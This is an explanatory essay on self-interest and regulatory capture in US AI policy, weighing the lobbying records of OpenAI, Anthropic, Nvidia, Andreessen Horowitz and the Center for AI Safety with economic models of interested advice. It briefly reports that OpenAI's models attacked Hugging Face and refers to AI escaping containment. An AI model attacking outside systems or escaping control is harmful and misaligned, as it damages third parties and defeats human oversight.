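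Some officials join AI companies after leaving government. Two from the Biden administration went to Anthropic, which wants tighter chip controls. Tarun Chhabra had helped design the administration's controls, and Elizabeth Kelly had led the government's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former army secretary, two months after he resigned from the Pentagon. Officials who hope for such jobs have a reason to please the companies while in office, although companies also hire people because those people already agree with them.

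The best evidence that the prospect of an industry job affects officials' decisions comes from outside AI. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. This finding supports rules that make officials wait before joining a company they have overseen. Such rules also make it harder for the government to recruit people who understand AI, because most of them work in the industry.

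Enforcement of conflict-of-interest rules may be a bigger problem than the rules themselves. An academic told Wei and colleagues that ethics offices reviewed conflicts less rigorously for AI than for older industries because they did not know the companies or the jobs in them. Training those offices would be cheap. Nobody appears to have measured whether waivers, recusals or waiting periods have changed any decision about AI.

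### Who brings evidence to regulators?

A federal agency that plans a new rule usually has to invite and consider public comments. One theory of capture holds that companies win at this stage by overwhelming officials with technical information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this theory on 2,664 comments about AI, submitted in response to 40 federal proposals or requests for information. They used AI models to find the sources each comment cited, then compared different kinds of commenters while holding comment length constant.

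| Commenter | All citations, compared with businesses | Research articles, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many | About 8 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times | About 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | About 5.6 times |
| Trade associations | 1.7 times | No clear difference |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

Businesses cited less evidence than every other kind of organisation, and most of it was websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may leave the legal argument to their associations.

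Companies were also not alone in citing their own work, as about 56% of the organisations did so at least once. Over half of all such citations came from 38 organisations, only ten of which were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to papers that had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues' figures show that universities cited their own research much more than businesses did, although the researchers write at one point that businesses most often refer to their own research.

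The study weakens the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with documents. It is less informative about whether companies have an information advantage, because the most valuable thing a company knows may be an unpublished test result, which need not be cited. Nine of the 17 experts in the earlier interviews worried about what companies withheld, such as details of how OpenAI built GPT-4. A former congressional staffer added that companies like to argue over technical details because they have data that their critics lack.

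Citing more evidence may not bring more influence either. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Other studies they review found that businesses had more influence on final rules than other commenters did. Even if companies cite the least evidence in public comments, they could still have the most influence through private meetings.

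Governments can reduce their dependence on companies by hiring technical staff. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute show that a government can produce its own evidence, but not that the evidence leads to better laws. In the United States, Google and Microsoft helped fund staff who worked on AI for members of Congress, according to a *Politico* report cited by Wei and colleagues. A former staffer told Wei and colleagues that more technical expertise sometimes made congressional offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. Those offices may have understood the subject better or absorbed the industry's outlook, and the interviews don't show which.

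Another safeguard is to pay public-interest groups to take part in policymaking. California does this for decisions about electricity and gas prices, where consumer groups can recover their costs if they make a substantial contribution to the outcome. AI policy has no comparable scheme, so there is no direct evidence of how one would work. The comments study suggests that civil society groups can already write well-documented submissions, so they might benefit more from money for staff to attend meetings before officials draft a rule. A European expert told Wei and colleagues that this early stage may matter most, because it determines what the law will look like.

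### Who pays for research and advocacy?

Companies can influence the experts whom officials consult. University researchers often need a company's computers or data to study large models, which gives them a reason to choose projects the company likes. A company can also pay for professorships, research centres or time away from teaching for academics who already agree with it. These academics may all be sincere, but officials will hear their view more often than its share of expert opinion would justify.

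Even some critics of the industry have ties to it. One researcher told Wei and colleagues about standing with a small group at an AI ethics conference, all very critical of corporate influence. When asked, a large share said they had at some time been affiliated with Google DeepMind.

Some groups address the public directly. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran Facebook and television ads in 2025 saying that the United States was in an AI race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, warned that uncoordinated state laws would give China a chance to get ahead. In 2026 he said that lawmakers who called for more regulation, such as Bernie Sanders, were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Kelly may be right that inconsistent state laws are a problem, but viewers would have judged the ads differently if they had known that Meta paid for them.

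Philanthropists have done something similar for AI safety. Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has supported the Horizon Fellowship, which placed people who work on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Biden's presidency. Coefficient Giving also funds the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who cover AI, including the one who wrote Transformer's history of the race argument. Wei was a fellow at RAND, which has also received money from Coefficient Giving, although Wei and colleagues credit their funding to RAND's supporters in general.

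A foundation does not sell AI models, so its reasons for paying for a congressional fellow differ from those of Google or Microsoft. But Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and the foundation's former chief executive joined the company in 2025. Even a donor with no hope of profit can narrow a debate if it is the single large funder, because researchers and journalists who depend on it may avoid offending it. Carpenter and Moss's three tests for capture would apply here too.

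Disclosure of the kind Transformer makes is easy and helps readers decide how far to trust an article, but it doesn't change who can afford to fund one. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding and public computing resources for researchers. Public funding would also put pressure on researchers, since governments can punish research they dislike.

### Can outside evaluators be independent?

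Many proposals for AI rules rely on outside experts to check what companies say about their models. These experts can be influenced in the same ways as officials. They go to the same conferences as company staff, may hope to work for the companies, and cannot do much without access to unreleased models.

METR, an American nonprofit founded by former OpenAI employee Beth Barnes, is the evaluator with the most at stake in this dispute. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits. People who doubt its independence could also point out that a company can deny METR further access after a critical report.

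METR's work in November 2026 gives some support to both sides. Anthropic let METR examine internal data, and METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration, which an evaluator that only wanted to please the company would not have done. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking METR's conclusion.

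An experiment on pollution provides better evidence about how to keep evaluators honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to test a different system on a random group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. According to results published in 2013, auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

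Anthropic's 2026 framework mentions random assignment and a common fund as options for AI. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because a second evaluator would need the same access to a secret model, and experts still disagree about how to test for some dangers. No government has tried the combination on AI companies.

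## How can one tell whether a policy argument is self-interested?

Critics of Dario Amodei, such as Karpf, can accept that he is sincere about the dangers of AI and still object that his plan for slowing it down benefits Anthropic. Even if both are true, the plan could still be good for everyone else.

People who ask whether an argument is self-interested may want to know whether the speaker would gain from it, whether the speaker believes it, or whether it is true. Any combination of answers is possible. In the missile gap dispute, the Air Force's high estimate of Soviet missile numbers and the Army and Navy's low one both served the interests of the services that made them, but only the low one was right. A lobbyist might claim that China is racing to AGI while privately doubting it, and the claim might later turn out to be correct.

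An argument can be sound even if the speaker stands to gain from it. If anyone can check the premises, it hardly matters who is speaking. For example, OpenAI complains that state AI laws differ from one another, and a reader can check this by comparing the laws. Motives matter when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something, such as how long a rule would delay an AI lab or what an unreleased model can do. They also affect what a speaker leaves out, so a lobbyist can mislead an official using only true statements.

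### What an interested adviser can tell an official

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a listener can learn from an adviser who knows more but wants something different. The adviser sends a message, and the listener then makes a decision that affects them both. The listener learns roughly what the adviser knows, and learns more when their interests are closer.

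Suppose a company knows exactly how long a safety rule would delay it, while the official writing the rule knows only that the delay is between zero and ten months, with every length equally likely. The official wants to act on the true figure, but the company wants the official to act as if the delay were one month longer. If the official believed exact figures, a company facing a four-month delay would claim five. The official would learn to subtract a month, the company would start adding two, and soon the official could learn nothing from the figures.

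A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose a company can say only that it faces a "short" delay, meaning less than three months, or a "long" one, meaning more. An official who hears "short" assumes the average for that range, 1.5 months, and one who hears "long" assumes 6.5. If the delay is two months, the company would like the official to assume three. Saying "short" produces an estimate 1.5 months below that figure, while "long" would produce one 3.5 months above it, so the company does best by telling the truth.

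If the company wanted to exaggerate by half a month, the official could rely on three categories, with boundaries at about 1.3 and 4.7 months. If it wanted to exaggerate by 2.5 months or more, the official could learn nothing from what it said. A company that calls every proposed rule a gift to China is close to the second case. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in part of the original proof, but the theorem is correct.

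The model assumes that the speaker loses nothing by lying and that the listener cannot check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, contrasts it with models in which speakers can hide facts but cannot invent them. In those models a listener should be suspicious of silence, because a company with good test results would normally publish them. Kartik studies the cases in between, where people can lie but lose something by doing so.

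Officials can ask for documents instead of summaries, and for testimony that carries penalties if it is false. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told reporters that there was no evidence of chip smuggling, but later acknowledged the smuggling to a Senate committee. The penalty for lying to Congress may have contributed to his change of position, although prosecutors had also made the denial much harder to repeat. A company's silence is harder to interpret in AI than in theoretical models, because the company may have a good reason to keep a test result from competitors or criminals.

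### How far should a claim change one's mind?

Suppose there are 200 claims that would help an AI company if officials believed them, and half are true. If the company makes 90% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones, officials hear 90 true claims and 80 false ones. An official who knows nothing else about a claim should therefore raise the estimated chance that it is true only from 50% to about 53% after hearing the company make it.

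A statement against interest is a claim that would hurt the speaker if people believed it. A company might make such a claim 30% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false. Over 100 cases where the claim is true and 100 where it is false, an official would hear 30 true claims and five false ones, so each claim heard would have about an 86% chance of being true.

| Speaker | Makes the claim if true | Makes it if false | Chance it is true, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
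|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that would gain | 90% | 80% | 53% | 11% |
| Expert without a stake | 70% | 20% | 78% | 28% |
| Company that would lose | 30% | 5% | 86% | 40% |

The last column shows that an unlikely claim can remain more likely false than true even when it goes against the speaker's interest. Silence can also be informative. If the company in the top row doesn't make a claim that would help it, the chance that the claim is true falls from 50% to 33%, a much bigger change than if the company had made the claim.

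If five companies with the same interest each made the claim independently, the official's estimate would rise to 64%. But companies often share lobbyists, trade associations and evidence, so five endorsements may provide little more support than one.

These percentages are illustrative, and in practice the hard part is deciding which row applies. When Amodei warns that AI could cause a catastrophe, his supporters see a statement against interest because the warning invites regulation, while his critics see an advertisement because a dangerous product sounds powerful. His supporters would therefore use the 86% figure and his critics the 53% figure for the same warning.

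*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Few companies would volunteer this to buyers of their shares. But investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, so Anthropic's lawyers would probably have included the warning even if they thought the danger was small.

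### Six tests and how they fail

**Has the speaker given up anything for the belief?** In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic, ten weeks before its shares began trading. Fortune (2026) reports that he thought both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. People seldom give up a job like that for a view they don't hold. But a sacrifice shows only that the speaker is sincere, and some apparent sacrifices are investments, since the venture capitalists who fund Leading the Future, for example, may get their money back many times over if Congress passes the laws they want.

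This test can also make sincere people look dishonest. In 2024, soon after he published "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund of the same name. Transformer reports that the fund manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, the industries he had wanted to expand in his essay. However, he had worked on the control of superintelligence at OpenAI before the fund existed. Anyone who expected AGI soon would have had reason to buy those shares, so he may well have acquired his financial interest because of his beliefs.

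The fund now gives Aschenbrenner a reason not to change his mind, which he did not have when he wrote the essay. It does well if companies build many data centres, whether or not China is racing, so it suggests that he believes in the boom but is not evidence that he is right about the Chinese Communist Party.

**Has the position stayed the same?** The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their AI between 2024 and 2026. When four competitors all change their policies in favour of the same rich customer, money is probably part of the explanation. But honest people also change their minds when they learn something, and a speaker with a fixed interest can be consistent, as tobacco companies were when they denied for decades that smoking caused cancer. It helps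 to ask what new evidence the speaker had at the time of the change, and whether every change was profitable.

**Do private requests match public ones?** Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said they often do not. But outsiders usually learn about private lobbying from leaks, and leakers choose which documents to release. A weak draft may also be a compromise by someone who wants a stronger law but doesn't expect Congress to pass one.

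**Who would escape the proposed rule?** A proposal that binds the speaker more than anyone else deserves some extra trust. But such a rule can still benefit the speaker by raising rivals' costs. And an exemption that helps the speaker may be justified, as it is when academics request one for open-source software.

One way to check is to ask what evidence would change the speaker's mind. A speaker who names that evidence in advance has made the position testable, but few people in the AI debate do this. Those who do can still name evidence that will never appear, or drop the condition when it is about to be met.

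One test is whether people with no apparent stake agree with a company's policy argument. This test is imperfect because those people may know less than the company, depend on the same funder, or have taken the claim from the company. They may also agree with the conclusion for incompatible reasons.

### The tests applied

The table applies the tests to four businesses and one nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety. It condenses long and disputed records.

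| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Nvidia | Andreessen Horowitz | Center for AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would it gain? | Yes, from most of its requests | From some, such as chip controls | Yes | Yes, through its investments | No profit, but more influence and perhaps donations |
| Costly action | Paused some training for two weeks | Turned away customers and lost defence work | No clear example | Large political donations, which may pay off | Its director gave up shares in a safety company |
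| Same position over time | No on licensing | Yes on chip controls, no on pausing | Yes on chip sales, no on smuggling | Yes | Mostly |
| Private matches public | Doubtful in Europe | Disputed | Little evidence | Little evidence | Little evidence |
| Who would escape the rules | Small developers and, since 2025, OpenAI itself from state laws | Small developers, but not Anthropic | Nvidia | Start-ups, including its own investments | None of the rules would apply to the center anyway |
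| Says what would change its mind | Seldom | Sometimes | Not in its main statements | Not in its main statements | Not in its main statements |
| Agreement from people without a stake | Some, on having one national law | Much on the dangers, less on its draft bill | Some, on open-weight models | Some, on the burden for small companies | Much, but for different reasons |

OpenAI and Anthropic have the longest records, because both have campaigned for particular laws since 2023.

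| When | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Asks Congress to license the most capable models | Promises to pause if its safety measures fall behind its models |
| 2024 | Opposes SB 1047 | Asks for changes to SB 1047, then supports it cautiously |
| 2025 | Opposes compulsory approval before release and asks for protection from state laws | Supports SB 53 and opposes the moratorium on state laws |
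| February–June 2026 | Proposes a federal version of three state safety laws, which would then override them | Drops its promise to pause alone, then proposes compulsory tests and a power to block models |
| September–October 2026 | Says it will discuss slowing down without waiting for an antitrust waiver | Calls for a coordinated slowdown, and a weaker draft bill leaks |

### OpenAI

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable AI models and take licences away from companies that broke the rules. He wanted to exempt small companies and open-source developers. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get approval before releasing a powerful model would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

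OpenAI can point out that in 2023 it wanted licences only for models above a high level of ability, and that it has preferred federal rules to state ones since at least 2024. It also kept discussing the dangers while it changed its position on how to address them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), which records companies' statements about extreme risks, includes a November 2025 OpenAI update on superintelligence safety.

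But models became much more capable between the two hearings, which should have strengthened the case for licences if OpenAI's reasons in 2023 were right. Altman's testimony also suited both OpenAI's competitive position and the politicians in front of him each time. In 2023 OpenAI was well ahead, so a licence might have protected it, and worried senators wanted to hear about rules. By 2025 it had close competitors, and the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted to hear about beating China.

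OpenAI's lobbying in Europe also raises doubts about its motives. In June 2023 TIME published documents showing that the company had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high-risk" under the AI Act. OpenAI replied that the officials had asked for its views. It sent those views in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released and eight months before Altman's testimony, and may have changed its mind in between, so the documents are weaker evidence of double-dealing than they first appear.

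OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is harder to classify. It paused some of its training after its models attacked Hugging Face, and lost two weeks in a close competition. But any company might have done so after an accident that embarrassing. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Anthropic has worked for stronger bills in that state. The record as a whole suggests that OpenAI's requests follow its interests fairly closely, but it doesn't show what Altman believes about the danger.

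### Anthropic

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models were about to reach a dangerous level of ability before it had adequate safety measures, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Few other companies had made a commitment that tested their sincerity so clearly.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of its policy as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews, and has an appendix on how the company's commitments depend on its competitors.

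The old policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise it and specifically mentioned that other developers might not make similar promises, so the change was not a breach of contract. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a promise to stop is most useful when stopping is expensive. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a cycle in which weaker promises speed up development, and faster development leads companies to weaken their promises again.

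Amodei's later call for a slowdown fits the executive's explanation, because he wants everyone to slow down together. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have been nearly useless, since the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. His reasons for changing his mind are AI's growing part in its own development and the Hugging Face attack. Both are real and recent, so his change of position is better than an unexplained reversal. But he named these reasons only afterwards, and he still has not said what would make Anthropic stop unilaterally.

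The strongest evidence of a gap between Anthropic's public and private positions is a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices before *Politico* published it on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) finds it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, apart from good provisions on security and on AI that escapes containment.

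| Subject | Anthropic's public framework, June 2026 | The leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Warns that companies may shop for lenient ones | Evaluators can certify themselves, with no licence |
| Blocking a model | Offers several options, including action by an agency | The Commerce Department must persuade a court, which need not defer to it or to the evaluators |
| State laws | Override them only with a very strong federal law | Overrides frontier safety laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois |

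The court would also have to consider how an order blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft only put the framework into legal language and left out newer ideas, such as pacing, that the company was still working on. He promised to revise the part on state laws, which he said was not precise enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply at length and rejects most of it. He objects that a company that circulates a bill tells Congress what it would accept. To him, the limits on blocking models seem to put Anthropic's business first, because officials need to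 stop a dangerous model immediately and argue about it afterwards.

Amodei answered critics in early December in a long post, available in Chinese translation in the news site 凤凰网's report *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He admitted that the draft looked too much like a complete bill and overrode too many state laws. He said he had not read it, because he did not consider it a serious attempt to pass a law. But he denied that Anthropic's private requests differ from its public ones, and promised that the company would support laws under which federal rules are mainly a minimum.

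He had not read the draft, so carelessness is a more plausible explanation than a secret plan. This also weakens his assurance about Anthropic's lobbying, since he evidently does not see everything his staff send to Congress.

Amodei's argument for involving a court doesn't depend on trusting him. He thinks that agencies with unlimited power to block products often become lax, while those that must justify themselves to a judge are more rigorous. The US Food and Drug Administration is one counterexample. It can refuse to approve a drug without first going to court, and companies complain more often that it is slow than that it is careless. But Anthropic also had a recent reason to fear arbitrary decisions, since the government had forced it to withdraw two models in June. Hashim thinks this explains much of the draft. A company that wants protection from unfair officials is pursuing its own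 interest, but that doesn't necessarily harm the public.

Several of Anthropic's actions have lost it business. It turned away customers with Chinese owners. In early 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the administration told federal agencies to stop using them. In the same December post, Amodei recalls spending hours a day on SB 1047 for several weeks while running a company of 500 people. He also read economics to find out whether the charge of regulatory capture made sense, and concluded that it mostly does not as critics apply it to AI. His conclusion belongs in the top row of the probability table because he is one of the accused, but he also concedes that Anthropic has biases.

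Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and by the end of the day the company was worth about $1.76 trillion. Its value later fell towards $1 trillion. Shareholders now have an interest in every rule Anthropic proposes, and executives can see each day what investors think a slowdown would cost. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained committed to making safety something companies compete on. Anthropic's record from before the listing is better evidence of what its founders believe than of what it will do as a public company.

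### Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz

Nvidia has changed its claims about China and smuggling but has consistently wanted to sell more chips. It used a different argument in July 2026, when it organised an open letter against possible limits on open-weight models. Nvidia would gain from avoiding such limits, because everyone who runs an open-weight model needs chips. Masnick (2026) supports the letter's cause and notes that most of the AI industry did too, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were missing from the initial signatories. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, after people had noticed their absence, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they think. Anthropic lost some goodwill by not signing, but that decision also suits a company that sells closed models.

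Nvidia responds to the charge of self-interest by saying that America wins when it shares its technology with the world. Nvidia would say this whether or not it were true, but officials can judge the claim by what happens to chip sales in China.

Andreessen Horowitz invests in many AI companies, including OpenAI. Its partners have opposed AI safety rules fairly consistently since 2023. They usually defend this by saying they speak for "Little Tech", the start-ups that cannot afford the lawyers and testers that large companies can. This is a reasonable application of Stigler's theory, and people with nothing invested in start-ups make the same point.

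One way to check it is to look at the exemptions in SB 1047. The bill's cost threshold excluded nearly every start-up, but the firm still opposed the bill. It could reply that many start-ups build on open models from large companies such as Meta, which might have stopped publishing them if the bill had become law. But if start-ups were its main concern, one might have expected the firm to seek amendments that protected open models, as Anthropic sought amendments to address its own objections. The public campaign instead aimed to defeat the bill.

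In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Marc Andreessen asked people who fear AI what evidence would prove them wrong. The question was fair, but he did not say what evidence would prove his own position wrong. He also treated the fear of losing control of AI as close to a religion, but by March 2024 he was worrying about an AGI arms race and poor security at American laboratories. These views don't quite contradict each other, because someone can fear a Chinese AGI without fearing AGI itself, but they suggest that he takes the technology's power more seriously when the danger comes from China.

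### The Center for AI Safety

A group that sells nothing can still have interests. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, depends on donations and public attention, and a frightening account of AI helps it get both. In 2023 it organised a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei and Altman signed it. In 2024 the center's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047.

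On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation", and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company". The center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), described the signatories as a rare coalition. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

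Some of the accusations are stronger than others. Anthropic does warn about self-improving AI while working on it. It also dropped its promise to pause, but did so openly, publishing the new policy and its reasons the same day. The leaked draft is some evidence of self-serving lobbying, though Anthropic's support for stricter bills than OpenAI or Google wanted counts against that charge.

Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. Mary Rasenberger runs the Authors Guild, whose members want AI companies to pay for their books. Many others, such as the mathematician Peter Scholze and the economist Oliver Hart, have no obvious financial stake but also no special knowledge of Anthropic's lobbying.

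Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories include both safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, sees this as a strength, saying that "people in this coalition disagree on almost everything" yet recognise the same danger. It would be one if they had reached the same conclusion from independent evidence. But a safety researcher may sign because they think Anthropic's rules are too weak, and an investor in open models because they think the rules are too strict. Their agreement shows that people from many camps distrust Anthropic, but gives Congress little guidance on what to do.

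Hendrycks has faced accusations of self-interest too. During the fight over SB 1047, critics pointed out that he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models and might have gained customers from the bill. In response, he gave up his shares. He has also advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, for a salary of one dollar and no shares. This arrangement removes most of the financial motive but leaves his connection to the company.

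But the center has also received millions of dollars from Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close links to Anthropic. If it had cared mainly about its income, it would have had some reason to attack a different company.
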